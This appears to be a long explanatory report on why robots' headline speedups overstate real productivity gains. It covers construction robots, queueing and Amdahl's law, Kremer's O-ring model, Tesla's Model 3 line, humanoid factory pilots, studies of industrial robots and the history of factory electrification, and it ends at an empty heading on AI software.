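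Raise does have evidence of a gain in the last term of the formula, the good share. At a 15-storey hospital building in Memphis, workers marked out the first two floors by hand, and their mistakes caused $100,000 to $130,000 of rework, according to the contractor's project manager in a company announcement published by Construction Dive (2025). The contractor then brought in the robot, which saved about 830 hours, according to the announcement. A robot no faster than the people it replaces could still be worth hiring on such a job. But the contractor turned to the robot because those two floors had gone badly, so they probably make manual work look worse than usual.

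### Breakdowns and queues

Breakdowns do more damage when other work depends on the machine. Tommelein and Coelho describe an example in *What is your Rationale and Approach for Investing in Industrialized Construction?* (2025). Walters & Wolf, an American company that makes glass and metal facades, bought a 16-axis cutting machine to do the work of three stations on its production line, faster and more precisely. Metal chips blocked its sensors, and it shut down at random until someone with technical knowledge restarted it. The machine ran only 40 to 50% of the time, while the manual stations managed 90% or more. (*A Decision Framework* at one point gives the 40 to 50% as downtime, which makes the machine look better than it was.)

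A machine that runs 45% of the time has to work twice as fast as one that runs 90% of the time to match its output. Even doubling the speed would not have restored the line's performance. When one of the three old stations broke down, workers at the others could carry on. The new machine combined all three steps, so every stoppage halted all of them and unfinished parts piled up. Workers further down the line could also do their steps faster than the machine did its own. The company made the machine faster with better clamps, cutting bits and lubrication, but couldn't make it more flexible. For future purchases, the company is considering simpler machines, perhaps one at each of the three stations.

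Operations researchers have a formula for how long work waits in front of a machine or a person:

waiting time ≈ V × u / (1 − u) × T

T is the average time to process one item and u is utilisation. V measures how irregularly work arrives and how much processing times vary, from zero for a perfectly regular process to about one for a very irregular one. Suppose each item takes ten minutes and V is one. At 50% utilisation an item waits ten minutes on average, and at 90% it waits 90 minutes. If V falls to 0.1, the 90-minute wait falls to nine minutes.

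A contractor can therefore keep a robot busy nearly all the time only by keeping plenty of unfinished work waiting in front of it. The shift's worth of bars ahead of TyBot is a small stock of this kind. Leaving the robot idle for part of the week may be better than delaying the whole deck until more bars are down.

The formula also shows how a machine can gain more from regularity than from speed. Zhang's *An Operations Science and Production System Optimization-Based Approach* studies a robotic laboratory at a wastewater treatment plant in north-eastern China. The robot measures out samples and chemicals for four pollution tests, work that analysts had done by hand. Across the four tests, it cut processing time by 54 minutes and waiting time by 144 minutes, so almost three-quarters of the saving came from shorter queues. A day's testing fell from 396 minutes to 198. Testing took up 8% of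 an analyst's working day, down from 31%, because the robot does most of the handling and the analyst mainly provides the supervision that Chinese rules require.

Those results come from a model, and the split between waiting and processing depends heavily on one assumption. Zhang had too little data to measure irregularity, so the model uses a standard value of 1.0 for every manual step and 0.1 for every automated one. That tenfold difference almost guarantees shorter queues. The robot's task times came from its vendor. Zhang checked the simulated testing times against the plant's records and the vendor's information, so the halving of the day's testing is more believable than the split.

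IronPros' *Rebar-Tying Robot Cuts Labor Hours and Work Duration on PA Bridge Replacement* describes how the contractor Brayman tied the rebar on two of the four spans of Pennsylvania's Koppel Bridge by hand in 2019, then used the TyBot robot on the other two. Brayman expected to save 20% of the labour hours but saved 34%, and the work took 34% less time, a speedup of 1.5. It kept its full crew and moved the workers who would have been tying to carrying and placing bars. It also planned the placing more carefully than usual so that the robot would not have to wait, and the crew tried to stay ahead of the robot.

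Brayman's chief executive co-founded ACR, so the company had a reason to present the result favorably. The robot also worked on the last two spans, when the crew already had practice on that bridge. Part of the 34% came from planning the bar placement more carefully, which a contractor could do without a robot. Brayman did so only because an idle robot would have been so visible.

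## Bottleneck tasks and the limit they set

Even a robot that runs at its rated speed, never waits and needs no helpers speeds up only its own task. The other tasks, called bottleneck tasks, take as long as before, so they limit how much faster the whole job can go, however fast the robot is.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes ten hours and one task takes up six of them. A machine that does the task three times as fast needs two hours for it. The other four hours don't change, so the job takes six hours and goes 1.7 times faster. A machine that does the task a thousand times as fast needs about 20 seconds, and the job still takes about four hours. No machine that does only this task can make the job more than 2.5 times faster.

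The same reasoning works for any job. Count the total time before automation as 1, and call the share that the task took p. The other tasks took 1 − p. A machine that works s times as fast needs p/s for the task, so the job now takes (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives:

speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1 / (1 − p).

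Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors that work side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on managing data, and this work seemed to have to happen in sequence. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve that share to 20%, but would almost certainly not cut it to a third of its size, or about 13%. He concluded that extra processors could make a computation at most five to seven times faster. His paper contains no equations, but the formula that later writers drew from it gives similar limits of 5 times for a 20% share and 7.5 times for a 13% share.

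The table shows how much faster the whole job goes for different values of p and s.

| Share of time the task took (p) | Task 2 times faster | Task 10 times faster | Task takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

When a task takes up a fifth of a job, how fast a machine does it has little effect on the total time. Going from a twofold speedup on the task to an infinite one raises the speedup of the whole job only from 1.11 times to 1.25 times. When the task takes up 99% of the job, the same change raises the overall speedup from about 2 times to 100 times.

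As more of a job is automated, the limit on its speedup rises slowly at first and then very steeply. In a job of ten one-hour tasks, automating the first makes the job 1.11 times faster. Automating the ninth doubles its speed, because it cuts the remaining work from two hours to one. Both steps save one hour, so the ninth is worth more only to someone who will use the time to do more jobs.

### A roof inspection

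We can work out p for a real job from the inspection drone in the Stanford comparison. The drone inspected a warehouse roof near Lima in 20 minutes instead of eight hours, which is 24 times faster, but the whole job was only 1.6 times faster.

1.6 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/24)

Solving this gives p ≈ 0.39. Eight hours is 39% of about 20, so the other 12 hours or so went on coordinating the work and repairing the roof's worn coating. The drone cut the job from about 20 hours to 13. Making the drone faster would have helped this customer very little, since even an instant inspection would have raised the overall speedup only from 1.60 to 1.64.

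The calculation assumes that coordination and repairs took as long with the drone as without it. Because 1.6 is rounded, p could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.41.

### What instant walls would save on a house

The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), an American trade body, asks its members what each part of a house costs. *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025) reports an average construction cost of $428,215 for a house that sells for $665,298. The rest of the price pays for land, finance, overheads, sales and profit. Only 41 of the 4,000 builders who received the survey gave usable answers, so the figures are a rough guide.

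The costs include materials, which a faster machine would not make cheaper. Vernon, in *Rapid Construction Techniques*, puts labour at roughly half of construction cost. The last column assumes that labour is half the cost of each item and that the builder passes the whole saving on to the buyer.

| Part of the house | Share of construction cost | Fall in price if it were free | Fall in price if only its labour were free |
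|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior wall finish | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Framing, including the roof | 16.6% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Drywall | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| All three | 25.5% | 16.4% | 8.2% |

Machines that put up, clad and lined the walls with no labour would therefore cut the price by about 8%, before counting the cost of the machines. The 8% is too high for walls alone, because the framing figure also covers floors and the roof.

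A bricklaying robot affects only the exterior finish. Suppose the house is all brick and its outer walls take about $12,200 of labour. A sixfold gain in output per person would save $10,200, or 1.5% of the price. A twofold gain, which is closer to what crews with SAM100 achieved, would save $6,100, or 0.9%. The sixfold headline figure is about three times too high, but it overstates the savings by only 0.6% of the price of the house.

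Pro Builder, a trade magazine, makes the same point about 3D-printed houses and calls the effect of halving framing costs insignificant. By Lynch's figures, halving them would cut the price of a house by about $35,000, or 5%, which a buyer would still notice.

A large speedup on one task may shorten a whole project only slightly. Fortune (2024) reported on a company whose robots build a house frame in two to five hours instead of the usual four to five weeks, a headline speedup of 32 to 100 times in working hours. According to NAHB's *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026), the average American house took 7.4 months to build, or about 32 weeks. Saving four to five weeks makes construction 1.14 to 1.18 times as fast. If the two to five hours cover only making the frame, a crew still has to put it up, and the gain is smaller.

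On average, another 1.4 months passed between a house's permit and the start of work. Even if construction took no time, the period from permit to completion would shrink only from 8.8 months to 1.4, a factor of 6.3.

### Houses that wait

Much of the 7.4 months is waiting, which a faster machine may not shorten. In *Cycle-Time Contributions of Hyperspecialization and Time-Gating Strategies in US Residential Construction*, Walsh, Sawhney and Bashford studied large home builders around Phoenix in the early 2000s. The builders hired 30 to 40 subcontractors per house and divided the work into 100 to 150 activities. Almost every activity got at least a day of its own, however short it was.

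One of those activities was packing fine soil around buried pipes, which labourers used to do with wheelbarrows and shovels. By the time of the study, one operator with a joystick-controlled conveyor could finish in under an hour, but the next crew still came the following day, so the house was finished no sooner. Time-lapse photographs of foundation work showed people adding to the house for only about 25% of the working time.

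Walsh and colleagues then simulated the foundation stage without making any task faster. With an overnight gap after every activity, the stage took 22 days. Removing nearly all the gaps cut it to 11, a bigger reduction than infinitely fast machines could have achieved under the old schedule. On real sites, Phoenix builders could not sustain even half-day slots, because superintendents had to make too many extra phone calls and visits.

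Over the preceding two or three decades, the typical time to build a house had risen from two or three months to between six and eight, even though crews had become more specialised and faster at their own tasks. Houses had also become larger and more complicated, but Walsh and colleagues did not think this explained the whole increase.

In the mid-2000s, Mark Hodges, an executive at the large builder Hovnanian Enterprises, described a similar pattern in Builder's *Making Time*. He said a typical house took about 150 days, and that on 75 to 100 of them nobody did any work that affected the finishing date. If those days had remained, the house would have been built only 1.5 to 2 times faster even if every trade had done its work instantly.

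The waiting isn't physically necessary. Vernon describes a competition in which crews built an ordinary house in under three hours, after months of planning and with many workers standing idle until their turn came. He expects that humanoid robots able to do every trade could build most houses in a day, because they could move straight to the next task and work through the night. He estimates that a house needs 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour. At a human pace, 100 robots working for 24 hours would supply 2,400 hours, enough for a smaller house. Such robots would push p close to one, where the gains in the table rise steeply. Vernon expects the remaining bottlenecks to be inspectors, and customers who change their minds.

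### Where the law misleads

Amdahl's formula adds up the task times, which is right only if the tasks happen one after another. Suppose that plumbers and electricians need eight weeks inside a building, and masons spend three of those same weeks working on the outside. Instant brickwork would save the builder three weeks of masons' wages, but the building would not be finished any sooner. The formula would count the masons' work as three weeks out of eleven and wrongly allow a speedup of up to 1.4. The finishing date depends only on the critical path, which is the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another.

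The formula can also underestimate a gain. The Jaibot pilot in Austin saved about two weeks on a job with only 12 hours of drilling because the robot changed the order of the work, which p does not account for.

When a task is automated, the people who did it can move to the tasks that remain. A crew might have four ironworkers who lay reinforcing bars for ten days while two others follow and tie them. If a robot takes over the tying and those two leave, the job still takes ten days. If they help lay bars instead, six people do the same 40 person-days of work in just under seven days. Brayman moved its workers this way on the Koppel Bridge. This works only where people can do each other's jobs, which is common among ironworkers and rare between electricians and masons.

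A machine can also add work that nobody had to do before. SitePrint, the layout robot that Caputo and colleagues timed, was slower than manual layout because it took longer to set up. The formula, in which speeding up a task always makes the whole job faster, leaves out the extra setup and would have predicted about 32 minutes instead of the actual 39. Dusty's robot in Los Angeles would have cut labour fourfold instead of threefold without the extra coordination.

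When work gets faster, people may ask for more of it. Gustafson (1988) raised this objection in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, after running physics simulations on 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The sequential part was 0.4% to 0.8% of the work, so Amdahl's formula predicted speedups of about 110 to 200, but Gustafson's team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. They had made each simulation larger as they added processors, because scientists with a faster computer usually want a more detailed answer in the same time.

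Gustafson's formula starts from the time on the new machine. If s′ is the share of that time spent on sequential work and N is the number of processors, then:

scaled speedup = N + (1 − N) × s′

Amdahl's formula applies when a customer wants the same result sooner, and Gustafson's applies when a customer wants more results in the same time, so the two are consistent.

The warehouse owner near Lima was partly the second sort of customer. A worker had inspected the roof once a year, which took eight hours. The plan was for a drone to inspect it twice a month, and those 24 inspections, at 20 minutes each, also take eight hours a year. Doing them by hand would have taken 192 hours.

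More frequent inspections should also shrink the repairs, which were the bottleneck, because the drone can find worn coating before the damage goes deeper. The students estimated that labour and repairs would fall from $136,000 a year to $17,000, plus $50,000 for the drone. The 1.6 figure therefore describes only the first inspection, and later jobs should go faster because there would be less to repair. These cost figures are projections based on the owner's estimates of damage, so the fall in costs is more certain than its size.

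### When mistakes multiply

Amdahl's law deals only with time, but bad work on one task can also spoil good work on the others. Kremer (1993) built an economic model on this idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one of its thousands of components, a seal called an O-ring, failed in the cold.

Kremer gives each task a quality q, the share of the product's full value that it is expected to keep after a worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. Leaving out equipment, the expected value of a product is the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together:

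value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In this model, a product that requires ten tasks is worth about 60% of its full value if each task is done at 0.95 quality, and about 90% if each is done at 0.99. Extra quantity can't make up for poor quality in the model, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

A fast but error-prone machine can therefore lower output. Suppose it takes over one of the ten tasks, which workers did at a quality of 0.95, and does it instantly at a quality of 0.8. If the task took 5% of the time, the job goes 1.05 times faster, but each product loses 16% of its value. The value produced per hour falls by about 11%.

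Where a mistake happens also matters. Kremer describes a version in which workers do tasks in sequence and throw out defective items along the way. A mistake late in the sequence destroys more finished work, so the most skilled people do the last steps. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas, and he painted the face and hands. An unreliable machine should then do less harm near the start of a process, if someone checks its output.

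Reliable machines have the opposite effect. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), argues that when automation makes some steps better or cheaper, the remaining human steps become more valuable. In Kremer's model, if a product takes ten tasks, raising the quality of one from 0.9 to 1 adds about 0.04 to the product's value when the other nine are at 0.9, and about 0.09 when they are at 0.99.

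In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to this model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If machines take over k of the tasks, the worker spends the same hours on the remaining n − k and does them better. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas calls this the focus effect.

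In the model, automating one of ten tasks gives the worker 11% more time for each of the other nine, and each is done 11% better. These gains multiply to a factor of about 2.6 (1.11 to the ninth power), so the firm breaks even with a machine only 39% as good as the worker was at the automated task. To break even, the machines must be at least 50% as good if five tasks are automated, and 77% as good if nine are.

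These numbers depend on quality rising in proportion to time, which can't continue for long. A mason who spends 11% longer on every joint doesn't build a wall worth 2.6 times as much. If quality can't exceed 1, meaning perfect, as in Kremer's model, and the worker was already at 0.95 on every task, the machine has to be at least 63% as good as the worker. For a worker at 0.99, it has to be at least 91% as good. The focus effect is therefore strongest in rushed work that people could do much better with more time.

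Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures that add up the share of a job's tasks AI could do will overstate how many workers AI displaces, because partial automation can raise the value of the remaining tasks and the worker's pay. Imas adds that whether employment rises depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If they don't buy much more, the firm needs fewer workers, however productive each one is.

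The last task is different because automating it removes the wage. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. In one, the worker has 19 other tasks and stays on the payroll. In the other, this is the only task left, so the firm saves the whole wage and has a much stronger reason to spend the money. One reader of the article pointed out that such jobs could become steadily more valuable and then disappear suddenly.

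The order of the tasks matters as well as their number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms that can hand AI several neighbouring steps as one block. If a machine can do five adjacent steps out of ten, a person hands the work over once and takes it back once. If those five steps alternate with human ones, the work changes hands at nearly every step, and each handover can add delay, as it did on the foundations in Phoenix. In the model, the gains arrive only when AI is good enough to make long blocks worthwhile. A firm could therefore benefit little from several rounds of better AI and then a lot from the next.

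## Factory robots, and how redesign narrows the gap

Factories remove many of the problems that slow robots down on building sites. The floor is flat, there is no rain, and the same part arrives in the same place thousands of times a week. Many new factory robots still don't deliver their promised gain soon after installation, so rough conditions don't explain the whole gap. Yet robots that factories have used for decades have raised output per hour across whole industries, partly because engineers rebuilt the work around them.

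### What surrounds the arm

An industrial robot comes as a bare arm with a controller. Before it can weld a car door, engineers must fit a tool to it, build fixtures that hold the door still, fence off the area, write a program and connect everything to the rest of the line. They call the finished station a cell and the work of putting it together integration.

In the Boston Consulting Group article *How Robots Will Redefine Competitiveness*, Zinser, Rose and Sirkin put the average cost of a spot-welding system in the American car industry at $133,000 in 2014. The robot's hardware and software made up only a quarter of that, about $33,000. Installing, programming and integrating it cost $46,000. The remaining $54,000 or so went mainly to peripheral equipment such as sensors, displays and safety barriers. Halving the price of the robot would have cut the cost of the whole system by an eighth.

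*Industrial Robot Integration*, a post on a company blog, gives a finer split for a typical cell.

| Part of the cell | Share of installed cost |
|---|---|
| Robot arm and controller | 30–40% |
| Controls, integration and programming | 25–35% |
| Gripper or other tool | 10–20% |
| Fixtures and presentation of parts | 10–15% |
| Safety guarding and scanners | 8–12% |
| Commissioning and training | 5–8% |

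A factory pays most of a welding cell's $133,000 cost before the first weld, so the cost per hour depends on how many hours the cell runs. Spread over five years, the cost is $26,600 a year, or $6.65 an hour if the cell runs two shifts, about 4,000 hours a year. Zinser and colleagues put the figure at about $8 an hour, including maintenance and running costs, against $25 for a human welder. But a cell that ran fewer than about 1,060 hours a year would cost more per hour than the welder, even before maintenance. A plant that welds the same car body for years can easily keep a cell busy enough, but a small workshop with many short orders may not.

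Switching a line from one product to another also takes up hours. The Czech company ABB Elektro-Praga makes electrical sockets on a robotic line that needs ten minutes to adjust to a new product. It changes products up to 30 times a week, so changeovers take at most five hours. If each one took two hours, 30 changeovers would take 60 hours of an 80-hour, two-shift week.

Lighter robots have made integration cheaper. Universal Robots sold its UR5 arm for $34,000 and put the average installed cost at around $50,000, so the arm was about two-thirds of the total. It can work beside people without barricades, and workers with no programming experience can set it up for a new task. However, it lifts only five kilograms, so it can't handle car doors.

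Integration cost helps explain why factories automate much less than they could. Zinser and colleagues estimated that American makers of transport equipment had automated fewer than 8% of their tasks, although robots could have done 53%.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

In 2017 Tesla began making the Model 3, an electric car. Car makers had long used robots to weld and paint bodies, but people still did most of final assembly, such as fitting the seats, wiring and trim. Tesla wanted machines to do much of this work too, and to carry parts to the line.

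Tesla missed its target of 2,500 cars a week for the first quarter of 2018, making 2,020 in the last week of March. In an interview with CBS, its chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed that the robots had slowed production (SupplyChainBrain). He also said Tesla had removed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" because it wasn't working (Business Standard). Korosec (2018), in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*, reported that Musk was turning back to people.

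One Tesla robot had to pick up glass-fibre mats and glue them to the top of the battery packs. Floppy material is hard for a machine to grip, and the mats held up the line. In a 2021 interview with the YouTube channel Everyday Astronaut, Musk said he had tried to speed up this step before asking what the mats were for. The battery engineers thought they reduced noise, and the noise engineers thought they protected against fire. Tesla recorded the sound inside cars with and without the mats, heard no difference, and stopped fitting them.

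People also took back part of final assembly. In June 2018 Tesla built another assembly line, with far less automation, in a tent beside the factory in about three weeks. The company reported making 5,031 Model 3s in the last week of that month, about a fifth of them in the tent. It had originally planned to reach 5,000 a week by the end of 2017.

Less automation was probably cheaper as well. On a call with investors that spring, Tesla's managers said that reducing automation would raise the company's gross margins (Morris, 2018, *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated*). Tesla still described automation as a central part of its plans in the shareholder letter it published just before the call.

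A forecaster could have anticipated the trouble. A month before Musk's admission, analysts at Sanford C. Bernstein called Tesla's plan to automate most of the work a "fallacy". Max Warburton, the report's lead author, wrote that Volkswagen and General Motors had tried to automate final assembly and failed. Tesla's experience is weaker evidence that final assembly can't be automated, because the company was also launching a new car, training new staff and trying to multiply its output within months.

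### Humanoid robots

Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid much of the cost of integration, because a robot shaped like a person could, in principle, work at a station designed for a person and move to another when demand changes. In public, the makers have often claimed more than their robots were doing at the time.

The American startup Figure AI announced an agreement with BMW in January 2024. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that Figure had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". According to BMW's account in Del Rey (2025), *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, one robot at a time was practising outside production hours at the plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from a container and placed them on a fixture, where other robots welded them. Sometime in March, a single robot began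 doing this task during production. Adcock threatened to sue a publication over its reporting on the BMW work, according to Temkin (2025), *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage*.

In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, Figure later published totals for the 11-month deployment. Its robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. For one robot, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or just under six months of weekdays, so the totals fit BMW's description better than Adcock's. But the robot still did regular work for months, which was more than a demonstration.

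The robot loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, three per cycle, which averages about 150 seconds per cycle, while the line required 84. The robot may still have met the requirement whenever it was loading, if it spent 44% of its running time on tests or waiting for the line. Figure also aimed to load more than 99% of cycles correctly and to need no human interventions, but it published only these targets, not the results. For labour productivity, the interventions matter most, because a worker who has to stand nearby to reset the robot could load the parts instead.

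BMW judged the pilot a success. In 2026 it gave the next model, Figure 03, a logistics job (Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*). The robot takes unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. A reporter for Automotive Manufacturing Solutions watched it do this but gave no speed (*Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*). In August 2026, The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* still described the humanoids at Spartanburg as undergoing field tests.

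UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, has been more candid about productivity. In January 2026 its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. A person also had to change the robot's hand between tasks. UBTech hoped to reach 80% by 2027. These figures come from The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026).

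Long hours can make up for a slow pace. Over 20 hours, a robot working at 30% to 50% of a person's pace does as much as the person would in six to ten hours. At 80%, it does as much as two people on eight-hour shifts. For this reason, Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa, thinks 80% might be enough. But the factory would need enough work to fill the night, and the robot would have to run unsupervised.

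Batteries are becoming less of an obstacle to such hours. Humanoids usually run for two to four hours on a charge when moving a lot, according to McKinsey figures in Construction Briefing's *What useful jobs can robots perform on sites*. MERICS, a German research institute, notes that the Walker S2 can change its own battery and work almost continuously. At the end of November 2026, UBTech launched a successor with a claimed battery life of eight hours, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026).

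### Cloth and seat belts

Aitu, a sewing technology company in Zhejiang, is testing robots that feed cloth to sewing machines. In July 2026, Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reported company figures showing that the robots separated pieces of cloth correctly 97% of the time with one product and one type of fabric. Aitu expected a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. Six weeks earlier, in *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026) by the Chinese news service 潮新闻, Aitu's chief executive had put a robot's output at 20% to 30% of a worker's. The article's reporter watched the robot at a trade fair take ten seconds just to bring a piece of cloth to the table.

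Both statements can be true. A robot working at a quarter of a worker's pace for three shifts a day would do three-quarters of one worker's shift. To pay for itself in 18 months, it could cost at most 13 or 14 months of that worker's pay, even if looking after it cost nothing. On a single shift, the limit would be four or five months' pay. At ten seconds a piece, a 3% failure rate means about 11 failures an hour, so the robot would need a minder or a way to correct its own mistakes.

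Another robot in Xinhua's article did work faster than a person. The G2, from PIABOT Robotics, cuts screw threads into aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per cycle and the robot took as little as 12.9, so at its best it was 1.4 times as fast. In a separate trial at an electronics manufacturer, the company says a G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error over an eight-hour shift, averaging one every 12.6 seconds.

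These jobs involve one station and one repeated movement. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, told Xinhua that humanoids do single processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving them on single processes and to start using them widely across several tasks between 2028 and 2030.

Orders are growing faster than evidence of productivity. UBTech delivered 500 factory humanoids in 2025 and aimed to produce 10,000 in 2026. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) reports that Hyundai will use its Atlas robots in its own plants from 2028. Tam said that manufacturers were ordering partly for fear of falling behind competitors. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis said that most humanoids in China were in government-sponsored research centres, which reveals little about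 commercial use. Forecasters should therefore treat sales as evidence of what buyers expect, not of output.

### Remote operation

A robot that looks autonomous may be teleoperated, meaning that a person is controlling it remotely. At a Tesla event in October 2024, for example, the company's Optimus humanoids served drinks and talked to guests while staff remotely controlled some of their actions. A video of a teleoperated robot is good evidence of what its joints and hands can do, but not of how much labour it saves.

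When each robot has its own remote operator, labour productivity rises only if the robot works faster than the operator could by hand, and current humanoids mostly work more slowly. Remote operation can still let people work from places with lower wages, and it saves labour if one person can operate several robots, as on some building sites.

Developers also use teleoperation to teach robots. BMW has tested Aeon, a humanoid from Hexagon. According to *Humanoid robots 'the future' of car making, says BMW*, people wearing sensors showed the robots different ways to pick up a part, and the robots practised other tasks in a simulated copy of the factory. This labour is a development cost if it ends when the robot starts work. If the robot needs new demonstrations for every new part, they are closer to a changeover cost that recurs with each product.

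Training robots on physical tasks is also slow. In the manufacturing town of Cixi, a centre with 40 robots expects to provide a little more than 90 hours of effective training a day once fully running, or about two and a quarter hours per robot.

### What established robots did for productivity

Fixed robot arms have welded, painted and moved parts in factories since the 1960s, and economists have measured their effects on whole industries. These measurements account for stoppages, human helpers and failed installations, because all of them affect an industry's output per hour.

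Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 to see whether those that added more robots per hour worked also raised their productivity faster. This comparison alone could mislead, because a fast-growing industry might buy more robots for other reasons. So they also used American data on occupations from 1980, before most industries had robots, to calculate how much of each industry's work consisted of tasks that robots could later do, and how much involved reaching and handling. Industries with more of this work had a stronger reason to adopt robots, whatever their later growth.

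They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, or roughly 5% over the 14 years. Total factor productivity rose too, and prices fell. Robots did not significantly reduce total hours of work, but the share of hours worked by low-skilled people fell.

That is a large effect for a small number of machines. Robots rose from about 0.6 to 1.5 per million hours worked. A five per cent gain on a million hours is 50,000 hours, so on a simple reading each added robot did the work of about 30 full-time people. Few robots can do that alone, so some of the estimated gain probably came from the new layouts, software and other equipment that factories installed at the same time. A forecaster can count those gains only if the firms in the forecast will make the same changes.

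*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compares changes in jobs and wages from 1990 to 2007 across 722 US commuting zones, areas in which people live and work. A zone was more exposed if its workers had been concentrated in industries that later adopted many robots. To separate the effect of robots from local booms and slumps, the paper uses the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict which American zones would be affected.

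One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%. These national figures account for the benefit to other areas from cheaper goods, and the losses in an affected area were about twice as large. With around 60% of adults in work, a thousand workers correspond to a population of about 1,670, so a drop of 0.2 percentage points means each additional robot reduced employment by about 3.3 jobs.

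The two results conflict less than they seem to. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied commuting zones, which include shops and other local businesses that lose customers when a factory cuts staff, while Graetz and Michaels compared industries across many countries. Productivity can also rise while jobs disappear. Both studies use data that end in 2007, long before the humanoids, so they describe what robots can do after decades of use.

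### Electric motors and factory layouts

The economist Paul David (1990) described an earlier delay of this kind in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, where he tried to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. Electric power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until around 1920.

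Factories of the time ran on a single steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many early adopters of electric motors replaced the engine with one large motor and kept everything else. They saved some power, but the machines still had to stand close to the shafts, and a broken shaft still stopped every machine connected to it.

The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and stop one for repair while the others kept running. In the 1920s total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David found that growth in the capacity of these motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

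Owners whose steam-driven factories still worked often had good reason to delay rebuilding, so the new layouts spread faster in growing industries that were building new plants anyway. A measurement of the gains from electricity in 1900 would have been accurate for the old layouts but a poor forecast for the 1920s. David cautioned against expecting computers to follow the same timetable.

### Parts, layouts and learning

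Robots have also done better when people changed the product. *Industrial Robot Integration* recommends giving parts a flat surface to grip, and fasteners that all go in from one direction. It advises making such changes before anyone cuts the tools that shape the part, because changes cost much more afterwards. These changes often remove whole fixtures from the cell. Tesla's mats were an extreme case, since removing them also removed the need for a robot.

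Changing the process can help even more. ABB Elektro-Praga built a new line on which camera-guided robots pick loose parts from a bin and assemble a socket every 2.3 seconds. The company says that output per shift rose about ninefold and that one worker oversees the whole line. If the old line needed more than one worker, labour productivity rose by even more. The gain is larger than any gain per person in the comparisons of building-site robots, but it is self-reported and covers only one part of the factory.

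Experience also makes integration cheaper. Between 2005 and 2014, the engineering cost of a spot-welding robot fell from $81,000 to $46,000, accounting for $35,000 of the $49,000 fall in the price of the whole system. Zinser and colleagues estimated that lower prices and better performance together improved the value for money of these systems by about 8% a year, enough to double it in a decade. Experience also leads to better machines. After its robots at BMW failed most often in the forearm, Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03.

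Some forecasts about industrial robots have been too low. Using data up to 2014, Zinser and colleagues expected annual shipments to rise from about 200,000 to more than 500,000 by 2025, and the number of robots in use to pass four million within the decade. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new installations in 2024 and about 4.7 million robots in use, so both predictions came true early. However, they were forecasts of adoption, not output per worker.

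RSS Manufacturing & Phylrich, a California tap maker with 72 employees, had an order for 700 valves a month, but its milling machine could make only 400 with two shifts of workers. The company bought a UR5 robot to load and unload the machine day and night, and filled the order in 11 days. It estimates that the robot paid for itself within a few months.

Output rose from about 19 valves per working day to 64 a day, a factor of 3.3, but going from two shifts to round-the-clock work explains only a factor of 1.5. The milling machine must therefore have been idle or busy with other parts for much of the earlier time. The gain came from keeping busy an expensive machine that the company already owned, so the robot did not need to load valves faster than a person could.

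## The same gap in AI software and office work

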